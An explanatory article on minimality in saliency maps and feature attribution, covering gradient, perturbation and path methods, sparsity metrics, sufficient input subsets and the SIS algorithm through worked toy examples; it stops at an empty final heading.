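# Minimality in feature attribution: do sparse saliency maps aid interpretation or hide what drives a prediction?

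## What a saliency map shows and what makes it minimal

A saliency map, also called a feature attribution, explains one prediction by a machine learning model. It scores each feature of the input (a pixel in a photograph, a word in a review, an amino acid in a protein) by how much it mattered to the output. People usually see it as a heat map laid over an image or a text. Engineers use saliency maps to debug classifiers, and biologists use them to check whether a model has learned anything real about a molecule.

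On a large input, a saliency map can mark almost every feature as significant, so many designers of saliency methods try to keep the map sparse. Users do not all agree that this is an improvement. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh et al., 2023) proposes a standard way to document saliency methods and reports interviews with nine people about which properties of a method they cared about. One of these properties was minimality, which is greater when a map marks fewer unneeded features as significant.

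A computational biologist in the group wanted minimal maps. Their models process long amino acid sequences, and the biochemist colleagues who interpret the results might otherwise have to go through the interactions of hundreds of amino acids. A developer of saliency methods, who studies a few inputs by hand, wanted to see every feature that bears on the prediction in order to catch spurious correlations, where a feature predicts the label in the data but has no proper connection to it. A radiologist was used to noise in medical images and did not expect minimal maps.

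Two of the nine rated minimality essential, three rated it nice to have and four rated it unimportant. The sample is small and includes four people from the researchers' own professional network, so it cannot show how common each view is. One of the four who rated minimality unimportant computes statistics over the maps of a whole dataset, so nobody has to read individual maps. Minimality also matters less when the input is short. Boggust and colleagues point to bioinformatics tasks where the whole input is nine amino acids long, so a map that shows every influence is still easy to read.

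### How methods score features

Boggust and colleagues sort the common saliency methods into gradient, perturbation and path methods. A toy model helps distinguish them. Its output is the sum of two features, capped at 1, so the input to explain, (1, 1), gives an output of 1.

A gradient method takes the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, which measures how fast the output changes as that feature changes slightly. One backward pass through a neural network yields all the derivatives, so these methods need little computation. Grad-CAM, a popular variant for images, uses gradients to weight the activations of an inner layer and produces a coarse, blob-like map. The known weakness of gradient methods is saturation. In the toy model, a slight change to either feature leaves the output at its ceiling, so both derivatives are zero and the map is blank, even though the output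 would be 0 without the two features. Plain gradients also tend to look noisy on real images, and SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the maps of many slightly perturbed copies of the input.

Perturbation methods change the input and measure how the output changes. The simplest, occlusion, hides one part of the input at a time. It also fails on the toy model, since either feature alone keeps the output at 1. RISE hides random parts of an image many times and scores each pixel according to the model's confidence when that pixel was visible. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. It adds the features one by one, records how much each changes the output, and averages these changes over all possible orders. In the toy model, whichever feature comes first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/2. The exact calculation needs the output for all $2^d$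 subsets of $d$ features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, puts the practical limit at about 20 features, beyond which software has to estimate the values.

Path methods start from a baseline, an input meant to carry no information, and move gradually to the real input, adding up gradients on the way. The best known, integrated gradients, goes in a straight line from the baseline $b$ to the input $x$. With $t$ for the fraction of the way covered and $\partial_i f$ for the derivative of the output with respect to feature $i$, that feature's score is:

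$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f\big((1-t)\,b + t\,x\big)\, dt$$

From the baseline (0, 0), each derivative in the toy model is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so each feature again scores 1/2. The scores add up to 1, the change in output between baseline and input. This is the sum rule, and every path method of this form obeys it. XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients, adds up the scores within each region of an image and divides by the region's area. Boggust and colleagues cite it as a method designed for minimality, because it marks whole regions rather than scattered pixels.

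Some of a saliency map's apparent minimality comes from the analyst's choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two features and explain its output at (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the scores (1/2, 1/2). With the baseline (1, 0), it gives (0, 1). The second map marks half as many features, though the model and prediction are the same. Both maps are correct. The first splits the credit for going from neither feature to both, while the second gives the credit for adding the second feature when the first is already present.

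### Masking, the threshold and sufficient sets

Besides scoring features, one can explain a prediction by naming a set of features and showing that the model reaches the same decision from those alone. This requires masking, which means replacing every other feature with a value meant to carry no information. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019) used each feature's average value in the dataset. They had also tried zeros, but these changed the predictions more, a sign that zeros carried information. Black and blur are common choices for images, but Boggust and colleagues warn that black pixels in an x-ray can indicate a fracture, and that integrated gradients with a black baseline would score those pixels as unimportant.

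The test also needs a threshold $\tau$, the minimum confidence at which the decision counts as kept. If $f(x_S)$ is the model's confidence when only the features in the set $S$ keep their values, then $S$ is *sufficient* when $f(x_S) \ge \tau$. Carter and colleagues set $\tau$ at 0.85 when they compared methods on positive beer reviews. A higher threshold usually requires more features. If an input with everything masked reaches the threshold, their method returns no set, because the model would make that decision about nearly any input and no particular feature explains it.

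A hypothetical spam filter illustrates the remaining definitions. The message reads "Claim your prize, send bank details". The filter's confidence that the message is spam is 90% if the message contains "prize" and either "claim" or both "bank" and "details", and 20% otherwise. Masking blanks out a word, and the confidence threshold is 50%.

The set {prize, claim, your} is sufficient, but it would still be sufficient without "your". A *minimal sufficient set* is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if you remove any part of it. The message has two such sets, {prize, claim} and {prize, bank, details}. The second is larger but still minimal, because all three of its words are needed when "claim" is absent. The *smallest sufficient set* is {prize, claim}.

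The literature is inconsistent about this difference. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes subset-minimal from cardinally minimal sets, whereas Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, use "minimal" for the smallest set. The difference matters in practice. Bassan and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set for a standard type of neural network is NP-complete even with a single fixed masking value, so methods that have to run on large inputs generally don't guarantee the smallest set.

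A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set and *necessary* if it belongs to all of them (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022, *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*). In the spam message, "prize" is necessary, while "claim", "bank" and "details" are relevant but not necessary. "Your" and "send" are irrelevant.

The two interviewees who disagreed wanted different sets of words. The biologist, who wants little to read, would be satisfied with {prize, claim}. The developer would want all four relevant words, since any of them might be a spurious cue. These sets differ because the message is redundant, meaning that more than one set of its words is enough for the same decision. Without redundancy, a single minimal set would contain every relevant feature.

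The developer's request is also harder to compute. We can test whether a word is necessary by masking only that word and checking whether the decision changes. There is no such shortcut for testing relevance, which Huang and colleagues proved to be NP-hard even for monotonic classifiers, where raising a feature's value can never lower the predicted class.

One partial answer is to report several sets. Carter and colleagues find one sufficient set, mask it, look for another among the remaining features, and repeat until those features no longer support the decision. They call each set a sufficient input subset (SIS) and the result a *SIS-collection*. The sets in a collection never overlap, but both minimal sets in the spam message contain "prize". Masking whichever set is found first therefore ends the search, and the collection holds only that set and omits at least one relevant word.

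Researchers define "necessary" and "sufficient" in different ways. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes a definition, used by some researchers, that calls features necessary if altering them changes the prediction. For a single word in the spam message, this is equivalent to belonging to every minimal set, but for groups of words it is not. Masking "claim" and "bank" together blocks both routes to the verdict, although neither word belongs to every minimal set. For sufficiency, Huang and colleagues require the decision to stay the same for every possible value of the other features, which is far stricter than requiring it for one masking value. Bassan and colleagues describe an intermediate version in which the other features take random values and the decision must stay the same with high probability. A set that is sufficient when the other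 features are filled in with average values may fail either of these tests.

### Two senses of minimality, and how to measure them

"Minimal" can describe the scores in a map or the set of features it marks. Scores are minimal when a few features account for most of the total, and a set is minimal when no feature can be dropped from it. Boggust and colleagues list measures of both kinds under minimality, but a map that does well on one kind may not do well on the other.

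Most measures in use concern the scores. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, divide the highest score in the map by the average score. They first rescale the map so that its scores run from 0 to 1, which can change the answer. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, use the Gini index, familiar from the study of income inequality. *H-Sets* (2026) writes it out for scores sorted from smallest to largest in absolute value, with $\phi_{(k)}$ the $k$-th of them:

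$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{|\phi_{(k)}|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}\cdot\frac{d - k + 0.5}{d}$$

The result is 0 when all features score the same and approaches 1 when one feature out of very many has the entire score. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) converts each score into its share $p_i$ of the total and computes the entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, which is low when the shares are concentrated in a few features. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, still uses entropy, along with a cruder measure, the fraction of features whose score exceeds a cut-off.

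Suppose two saliency maps each score five features. Map A has the scores (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0) and map B has (0.3, 0.25, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1). The average score is 0.2 in both.

| Measure | Map A | Map B | All credit on one of five features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum divided by mean | 4 | 1.5 | 5 |
| The same after rescaling to 0–1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Gini index | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Entropy (lower is sparser) | 0.64 | 1.54 | 0 |
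| Fraction of scores above 0.05 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 |

Map A ranks as sparser in every row, but these numbers don't show whether either map marks a feature the model doesn't need.

We can see why if each map comes from a model that adds up its features, weighted by the scores shown. All five features equal 1 in the input, and masking sets a feature to 0. Integrated gradients then reproduces the weights exactly, so both maps are accurate, and both models output 1. With a threshold of 0.95, all three marked features in map A's model are needed, because masking any of them brings the output down to 0.9 or less. The same is true of all five features in the other model. Neither map marks an unneeded feature, yet map A has a ratio of 4 and the other a ratio of 1.5. With a threshold of 0.75, the first feature of map A is enough by itself, since it gives an output of 0.8. The other two marked features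 are then no longer needed, but the ratio is still 4.

None of these measures depends on which feature has which score. Shuffling the scores of map A so that 0.8 lands on a feature the model never uses would leave every figure in the table unchanged. A map of the spam message that puts nearly all the credit on "your" would get the same ratings as one that puts it on "prize".

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio doesn't take the model's output into account and offer it as a complement to measures that do. They also show that the ratio can change when the model stays the same. They multiplied the scores of one saliency map by a constant and passed them through a softmax, a function that exaggerates differences, which produced a series of increasingly focused maps without changing the order of the pixels. The ratio also depends on the attribution method. For one network trained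 on photographs of birds, it averaged 5.28 with Grad-CAM and 8.54 with a related method called Ablation-CAM. Chalasani and colleagues changed the network itself. They trained image classifiers to withstand small changes designed to fool them, and found that the resulting maps had a clearly higher Gini index than those of ordinary classifiers. The index alone therefore can't be used to tell whether a sparse map reflects a model that relies on fewer features or only a different way of drawing the map.

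*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes that a map of all zeros gets the best possible score on a measure that counts how much of the map is active. The gradient method produced such a map for the toy model with a ceiling. The Gini index and entropy can also penalize an accurate map. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of remote sensing images, observes that when the evidence for a class covers most of the scene, an accurate map has to be spread out, and these measures then rate it as too complex. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) calls entropy convenient to compute but leaves open whether it matches how people think of complexity.

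One measure, effective complexity, partly takes the model into account. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) defines it as the smallest number of top-scoring features that keeps the model's expected loss within a chosen tolerance when the values of the rest are unknown. If we treat a fall in output as the loss in the two adding models, mask the rest with zeros and allow a fall of 0.3, map A needs one feature and map B needs three. The shuffled version of map A would need more than one, because its top-scoring feature contributes nothing.

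The most direct check for minimality is to keep only the features the map marks, confirm that they are sufficient, then mask them one at a time. If the confidence stays at or above the threshold, the masked feature was not needed. For map A at a threshold of 0.75, masking the second feature leaves an output of 0.9, so that feature is superfluous. No ratio or index could identify which feature is superfluous. The check requires choosing a masking value, a threshold, and a cut-off for which scores count as marked. It also does not test features outside the set, so {prize, claim} passes without "bank details" being considered.

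Checking features one at a time can also miss a smaller sufficient set. Carter and colleagues guarantee that no single feature can be removed from any set their method returns, but they do not guarantee that no group of features can. Huang and colleagues show that testing single features is enough when sufficiency is monotone, meaning that adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Their own strict definition ensures monotonicity, but masking with a fixed value does not. For example, a sentiment model reading "not bad, good" might need a confidence of 0.85 to give a positive verdict. Its confidence is 0.95 on all three words, 0.7 on "not bad", 0.5 on "bad, good" and 0.1 on "not good". Masking any one word loses the verdict, so the full set passes the check. But the model's confidence on "good" alone is 0.9, so the other two words were not needed.

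## The case for showing few features

Supporters of sparse maps argue that people cannot weigh hundreds of marked features, that much of what a dense gradient map marks is noise, and that anyone can test on the model whether a small set of features is enough to produce the prediction. These arguments are separate, so a short map would still be easier to read even if the noise argument failed.

### The cost of reading a long map

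Carter and colleagues call sparsity "imperative for greater interpretability" when an input has many features. The work of reading a map can grow faster than the input. The biochemists mentioned in the interviews, for example, look at how amino acids interact, and nine amino acids form 36 pairs while 300 form 44,850. Anyone given a map of that size will skim it, which also leaves features out, but without any test of whether the model needed them.

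Chalasani and colleagues give the example of a model that decides on loans. Customers, data scientists and regulators all want a simple explanation of each decision, so features that have little effect on the decision should receive attribution scores close to zero.

Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026), in *DD-CAM*, criticize "cluttered saliency maps that obscure which features are truly necessary". They expect focused maps to reduce cognitive load, and cite two psychology papers that estimate the capacity of short-term memory at about four and about seven items. These papers support the claim only indirectly, because a heat map stays on the screen while people study it, and people may take in a connected patch of a thousand pixels as a single item. The number of marked pixels in an image is therefore a poor guide to how hard the map is to read. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019),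 in *XRAI*, observe that a sketch of a cat is easy to recognize, while a small patch of its fur with the same number of pixels is not.

### Noise in gradient maps, and SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled, with high scores on pixels that seem randomly chosen. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggest in *SmoothGrad* that the speckle comes from "essentially meaningless local variations" in the derivatives. They gradually added a small amount of random noise to one image. The first and last versions looked identical to a person, and the network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply between versions, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

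A two-feature model shows how such variation can hide which feature matters. Let the output be $f(x, y) = x + 0.001\sin(1000y)$, and suppose we explain it at $y = 0$. Changing $y$ can't move the output by more than 0.001, so for practical purposes only $x$ matters. But the derivative is 1 for both features, so a gradient map marks them equally.

SmoothGrad deals with this by averaging. It makes $n$ copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, computes a gradient map $M$ for each copy, and takes the mean:

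$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

In the example, the derivative for $x$ is 1 in every copy, so its average is 1. The derivative for $y$ is $\cos(1000y)$, which varies between −1 and 1 from copy to copy, so its values mostly cancel when averaged. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and 50 copies, the average for $y$ is typically within about 0.1 of zero.

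For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values. They saw little improvement beyond 50 copies, which require 50 backward passes, compared with one for the plain gradient. The same averaging also works with other gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients. A later variant, NoiseGrad, perturbs the network's weights instead of the image, and FusionGrad perturbs both. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) groups all three as methods that add noise to reduce noise.

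SmoothGrad's averaging has side effects. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the averaged map is slightly less precise about the exact input than the raw gradient, because it also reflects the input's neighbors. Some of the noisy copies also contain pixel values that no real image can have. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), this adds noise to almost every SmoothGrad map, with a share of about 12.6%.

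Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images by eye and found the SmoothGrad maps more coherent than plain or integrated gradients, meaning that the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. That criterion assumes that the network uses the object. If a network recognizes gazelles partly by the grass around them, an accurate map should highlight the grass, but it would count as less coherent for doing so.

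### Scoring regions instead of pixels

XRAI instead produces a cleaner map by scoring whole segments of the image. Kapishnikov and colleagues developed it in response to a weakness they found in integrated gradients. They built artificial two-pixel models whose output is 1 at one exact pair of values and falls below 0.5 at the surrounding grid points, so both pixels are essential. Integrated gradients sometimes gave one of them a score of zero, because the method also depends on how the model behaves far from the input, along the line from the baseline. The two scores still added up to 1, as the sum rule requires, so the total for a group of pixels can be reliable even when the split within the group is not. In *A-FMI*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) make the related argument that because neighboring pixels carry nearly the same information, small changes can greatly change individual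 pixels' scores.

XRAI works in four steps:

1. Divide the image into segments with a standard algorithm that follows edges. XRAI does this at six levels of coarseness, so the segments overlap and the result depends less on any one division.
2. Compute integrated gradients from a black baseline and from a white one, and combine them. The white baseline lets dark pixels score too, such as those in the middle of a black beetle.
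3. For each segment, add up the scores of its pixels and divide by its area. Select the segment with the highest result.
4. Repeat with the remaining segments until the selection covers the image. The order of selection is the ranking.

Suppose a bird's head covers 200 pixels whose scores total 0.4, its body covers 1,000 pixels whose scores total 0.5, and the sky covers 5,000 pixels whose large positive and negative scores cancel out. The average scores per pixel are 0.002, 0.0005 and 0, so XRAI ranks the head first, then the body, then the sky. A pixel map of the same scores would show a speckled sky.

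To compare methods, Kapishnikov and colleagues blurred each image, sharpened the highest-ranked parts first, and tracked how soon the classifier's accuracy recovered. On ResNet50, a common image network, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.728 for XRAI, 0.727 for Grad-CAM, 0.579 for integrated gradients with the same two baselines as XRAI, and 0.473 for a random ranking. XRAI's large lead over integrated gradients depends partly on plotting accuracy against the compressed file size of the partly sharpened image. The researchers chose file size over sharpened area because using area would heavily penalize methods that mark connected regions.

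XRAI also matched human outlines of the objects better than Grad-CAM did (0.836 against 0.742 on one measure), but this comparison again assumes that the network relies on the object. Zhang and colleagues object that region methods depend heavily on segmentation quality. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022), which applies XRAI to app screens, warns that summarizing by region may leave out important details.

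### Whether the noise is in the map or in the model

Smilkov and colleagues concede that the speckled maps may be "faithful descriptions of what the network is doing". If scattered pixels are central to the network's decisions, a cleaner map would be less accurate.

The model with the sine term shows that both maps can be right. Raising $y$ from 0 to 0.0001 increases the output by almost exactly as much as raising $x$ by 0.0001. The plain gradient is therefore correct about very small changes, which matter to someone studying how an attacker could nudge the model. SmoothGrad is correct about changes large enough to affect the decision. Anyone who calls the score for $y$ "noise" is assuming that the larger changes are the ones of interest.

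In real networks, the discarded scores can also matter for larger changes. In one example from *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) made a gradient map sparser after computing it. They then scored the map by how far the output fell as they removed pixels, starting with those ranked most important. The sparser map scored more than 82% lower than the original, so its ranking was much worse at finding pixels that affect the output. The example covers only one image and one way of making a map sparser, but it shows that doing so can remove real information.

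Gong and colleagues defend sparse maps by arguing that the model should be changed instead of the map. If training produces a network whose plain gradient is already sparse, the map needs no cleanup afterwards and loses no fidelity to the gradient.

### Training models that have sparse gradients

The usual way to do this is adversarial training, which engineers developed to make networks harder to fool. At each step, an algorithm searches for the small change to a training image that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered image. The standard limit allows every pixel to change by up to $\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$, the worst change moves each pixel by the full amount in whichever direction increases the loss $L$, so the damage is approximately:

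$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \sum_i \delta_i\, \partial_i L = \varepsilon \sum_i |\partial_i L|$$

Training against this attacker therefore penalizes the sum of the absolute gradients, which favors gradients concentrated on few pixels. For example, the gradients (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have length 5, but their absolute values sum to 5 and 7 respectively. An attacker limited by the total length of the change would do equal damage in both cases, so training against that attacker would not favor the concentrated gradient.

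Chalasani and colleagues proved a version of this for one-layer networks. Adversarial training pushes a feature's weight towards zero when the feature correlates weakly with the label compared with $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, adversarial training raised the average Gini index of the integrated-gradients maps by 0.081 and lowered accuracy by 0.57%. An ordinary penalty on the size of the network's weights raised the index by only 0.022 and lowered accuracy by 1.51%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, adversarial training raised the index by 0.06 and lowered accuracy by 4.7%.

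Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended the theory to two-layer networks. They proved that a close variant of adversarial training selects, among equally accurate classifiers, one that balances a small sum of absolute gradients against low complexity. This holds as data and network size grow and $\varepsilon$ shrinks at a suitable rate. In their experiments with much deeper networks, training with small values of $\varepsilon$ gave sparser gradients and accuracy comparable to ordinary training. Training against an attacker limited by total length did not increase sparsity, a result expected from the calculation above.

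Other results are less encouraging. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, raised the Gini index of plain gradient maps on CIFAR-10 from 0.49 to 0.68, but accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.5%. On ImageNette, a small subset of the ImageNet photographs, the index rose only from 0.51 to 0.53, while accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8%. They also report that the sparser maps sometimes discard structurally relevant regions and became more likely to change when the output hardly did. Blurring the network's internal feature maps during training clearly reduced this instability on Fashion-MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the instability score fell only from 2.55 to 2.54, still above the ordinary network's 2.33.

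The defenders' reply works for people who are still building a model and can accept the loss in accuracy. It doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a model already in use, because the sparse map describes the retrained network. Retraining also shouldn't be expected to remove every spurious cue. In the one-layer proof, the features that shrink are those weakly related to the label, and a watermark that appears on nearly every photograph of one class is strongly related to it.

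### A claim that anyone can check

Showing fewer features makes an explanation easier to check, regardless of how clean the map looks. Presenting {prize, claim} as a minimal sufficient set for the spam message makes a prediction about the filter that three runs can test: one with only these two words, and one with each word dropped from the pair. In general, a set of $k$ features takes $k + 1$ runs, and the checker doesn't need to know how the set was found.

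We can test whether a small set of features is sufficient for a model's decision, but a score of 0.3 on one pixel of a diffuse heat map gives us no comparable prediction to test. If the map obeys the sum rule, we can check the total, but that check wouldn't detect whether two pixels' scores had been swapped. Carter and colleagues also contrast their sufficient sets with explanations that look for features whose removal changes the decision. Whether removing a feature changes the decision depends on the rest of the input, while a sufficient set supports the decision by itself.

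A picture made from the set may not keep this advantage. Khadka and colleagues look for minimal sets of a network's internal units, in which switching off any one unit is guaranteed to change the predicted class. They then blend the selected units into a heat map and enlarge it to the size of the image, which they acknowledge can blur the location. The method doesn't guarantee that the highlighted pixels are themselves sufficient for the prediction. On 1,000 chest X-rays, their maps overlapped with radiologists' markings better than those from any of the seven rival methods, but only about 31% of the highlighted area fell inside the markings.

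Even a set that passes the check shows only that its features are enough for the prediction. Supporters of minimal sets do not claim that the unmarked features have no influence. The spam message has two minimal sets, and Khadka and colleagues say that their method returns one of possibly many, with each unit necessary only to that set. Kapishnikov and colleagues warn that the smallest sufficient region misses "less important but potentially useful or problematic regions in the image". In their example of a husky in the snow, the dog alone is enough for the right answer, but they want the practitioner to find out that the snow matters too. XRAI therefore ranks the whole image and lets the person reading the map choose the cut-off.

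## How a minimal set of features is found

An input with $d$ features has $2^d$ subsets, too many to test them all for a photograph or a long text. Practical methods test only a small fraction. They differ in how they choose which subsets to test and in the criterion a subset must meet to count as sufficient.

### The Sufficient Input Subsets algorithm

The SIS algorithm needs no access to the inside of the model, only the ability to run it on masked inputs. Carter and colleagues designed it to find a collection of non-overlapping sets $S_1, \dots, S_K$ that meets three criteria:

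1. Each set is sufficient: $f(x_{S_k}) \ge \tau$.
2. No smaller set inside $S_k$ is sufficient.
3. With the whole collection masked, the remaining features $R$ no longer support the decision: $f(x_R) < \tau$.

The algorithm has three procedures. BackSelect decides the order in which to mask the features. It starts with every feature visible and an empty stack. At each step it tries masking each visible feature $i$ in turn, and permanently masks the one whose loss hurts least:

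$$i^* = \arg\max_{i \in S} f(x_{S \setminus \{i\}})$$

It puts that feature on top of the stack and repeats until no features are visible, so the features that stayed visible longest end up at the top.

FindSIS builds the set from a fully masked input. It takes features off the top of the stack one at a time, restores each one's value, and stops as soon as the confidence reaches $\tau$.

SIScollection runs these two procedures, masks the set they produce, and repeats with the features that are left. It stops when the model's output on those features falls below $\tau$. The published pseudocode returns only $S_1$ to $S_{k-1}$, which would drop the last set found. This looks like a mistake, because the algorithm's second proposition, discussed below, holds only if $S_k$ is included.

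Working backwards, by removing features from the full input, helps when features matter in combination. If a model responds only to two words together, adding either word to a blank text changes nothing, so a search that starts from a blank text has no basis for choosing which word to add first. But masking either word in the full text lowers the model's confidence.

BackSelect also has to continue after the confidence first falls below $\tau$, because the confidence can rise back above it. Carter and colleagues show this for a handwritten 9 and a threshold of 0.7. Stopping at the first dip would have given a set with a confidence of 0.700, while the full sweep found a visibly smaller one with a confidence of 0.704.

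### A run on four features

Take a model with features $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, all equal to 1 in the input, and let masking set a feature to 0. The threshold is 0.7 and the confidence is:

$$f = \max(0.2a + 0.3b + 0.45c,\; 0.8d)$$

The full input scores 0.95. BackSelect proceeds as follows:

| Visible features | Confidence after masking each one | Feature masked |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | a: 0.80, b: 0.80, c: 0.80, d: 0.95 | d |
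| a, b, c | a: 0.75, b: 0.65, c: 0.50 | a |
| b, c | b: 0.45, c: 0.30 | b |
| c | c: 0 | c |

The stack is now $c$, $b$, $a$, $d$ from top to bottom. FindSIS restores $c$, which gives 0.45, and then $b$, which gives 0.75. This exceeds the threshold, so the first set is $\{b, c\}$.

With $b$ and $c$ masked, $a$ and $d$ still give a confidence of 0.8, so SIScollection starts a second round. BackSelect masks $a$ first, because masking $d$ would lower the confidence more, and FindSIS returns $\{d\}$. The remaining feature, $a$, gives a confidence of only 0.2, so the search ends with the collection $\{b, c\}$, $\{d\}$.

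The smallest sufficient set is $\{d\}$, but the algorithm found it second. BackSelect had masked $d$ first because the other three features together gave a higher confidence than $d$ did. Anyone who stopped after one set would see only $\{b, c\}$ and would not learn that a single feature is enough.

### What SIS guarantees

Carter and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that no single feature can be dropped from any returned set without losing sufficiency. Suppose FindSIS returns five features. The top four on the stack were not sufficient, and those four are what remained after BackSelect masked the least harmful of the five. Masking any of the others would have left the confidence no higher, so it would also have been below $\tau$. In the same proposition, they prove that the returned set is the smallest sufficient one among all the sets BackSelect tested in that round.

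By Proposition 2, masking the whole collection brings the confidence below $\tau$ unless the collection covers every feature. The first and third criteria therefore hold exactly, but the second holds only for removing one feature at a time.

In the earlier example "not bad, good", SIS would return all three words, although "good" alone is enough. BackSelect masks "good" first, because "not bad" leaves the model more confident than either other pair does. "Good" is then at the bottom of the stack, so FindSIS restores it last (assuming that neither "not" nor "bad" is enough alone).

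Greedy search can also leave the smallest set out of the collection. The collection for the spam message holds only the first set found. Which set that is depends on how BackSelect breaks a tie, since masking any one word other than "prize" leaves the confidence at 90%. If BackSelect masks "claim" first, the collection is {prize, bank, details}. Proposition 2 still holds here, because "claim" can't support the verdict without "prize". Carter and colleagues write that a decision can be "unequivocally attributed" to the SIS-collection, but here that attribution would leave out "claim".

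For some models, greedy search is guaranteed to find the smallest set. If the confidence is an increasing function of a weighted sum of the features, the search picks the features with the largest contributions, so no other set of the same size gives a higher confidence. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks.

Checking single features can miss a smaller sufficient set, but this was rare in experiments on decision trees cited in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023). Of the sets that passed the single-feature check, 99.8% contained no smaller sufficient set. The experiments counted a set as sufficient if the decision stayed the same with high probability when the other features were filled in at random. The figure can't be assumed to hold for image networks, where features interact in far more complicated ways.

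### Faster search with gradients

BackSelect needs $d + (d-1) + \dots + 1$, or about $d^2/2$, model calls for each set. That is about 5,000 calls for a DNA sequence of 101 bases and 525,000 for a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels. Running each step's candidates in parallel reduces the waiting time to about $d$ steps per set, but the total computation stays the same.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, wanted to apply the method to photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, for which finding one set would have taken about 4 billion calls. They developed Batched Gradient SIS, which changes BackSelect in two ways. First, it uses one backward pass to estimate how the confidence would change if each pixel were slightly masked, rather than testing each pixel separately, and masks the pixels with the highest estimates. Second, it masks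 pixels in blocks of 100. FindSIS then restores whole blocks until the confidence reaches $\tau$.

Finding each set in an image now takes about 900 gradient computations, and the researchers processed each batch of 32 images in one to two minutes on ten graphics cards. Every returned set is still sufficient, because FindSIS checks it on the model. But Proposition 1 no longer applies, because the procedure never tested removing single pixels. Carter, Jain and colleagues say the sets may be larger than those from the original algorithm.

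The four-feature model with blocks of two shows both effects. The gradients put $d$ and $a$ in the first block and $b$ and $c$ in the second, so FindSIS returns $\{b, c\}$ after two gradient computations instead of ten model calls. In the next round, only the block $\{a, d\}$ is left, so the procedure returns both features, although $d$ alone would be sufficient.

### Optimized masks with a size penalty

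Another approach treats the choice of features as a continuous optimization problem. Each feature gets a mask value $m_i$ between 0 (fully masked) and 1 (fully visible), and gradient steps adjust all the values together. With $b$ for the masking values and $\lambda$ for the price of showing a feature, one version of the problem is:

$$\max_{m \in [0,1]^d} \; f\big(m \odot x + (1-m) \odot b\big) - \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

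Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi introduced a method of this kind in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017). It can also work in the opposite direction, looking for a small region whose removal sharply lowers the network's confidence. Carter and colleagues object that such a search can produce adversarial artifacts, which are odd patterns that fool the network without showing what it normally uses. The method therefore favors masks that are smooth as well as small.

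A penalty trades confidence against size, so the best set depends on $\lambda$, the penalty per feature. In the four-feature model, $\{a, b, c\}$ is best at $\lambda = 0.05$, with a value of $0.95 - 0.15 = 0.80$ against 0.75 for $\{d\}$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, $\{d\}$ is best, with 0.70 against 0.65. When $\lambda$ is above 0.8, the best choice is to show no features.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi avoided this choice in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019). Their method fixes the size of the visible area and searches for the smooth mask of that size with the greatest effect on the output. Repeating the search at several sizes shows how small a region can be and still reach a given confidence. The four-feature model already reaches 0.8 with only $d$ visible, so this procedure would stop at $\{d\}$.

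On a real network, gradient steps may settle on a mask that is only locally optimal, so neither method guarantees the smallest region. Mask values can also fall between 0 and 1, which leaves some pixels partly blurred. When the mask is rounded to a definite set of pixels, that set may no longer be sufficient. The optimization doesn't ensure that it is, but running the model on the image with the rounded mask applied can check.

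### Delta debugging on internal units

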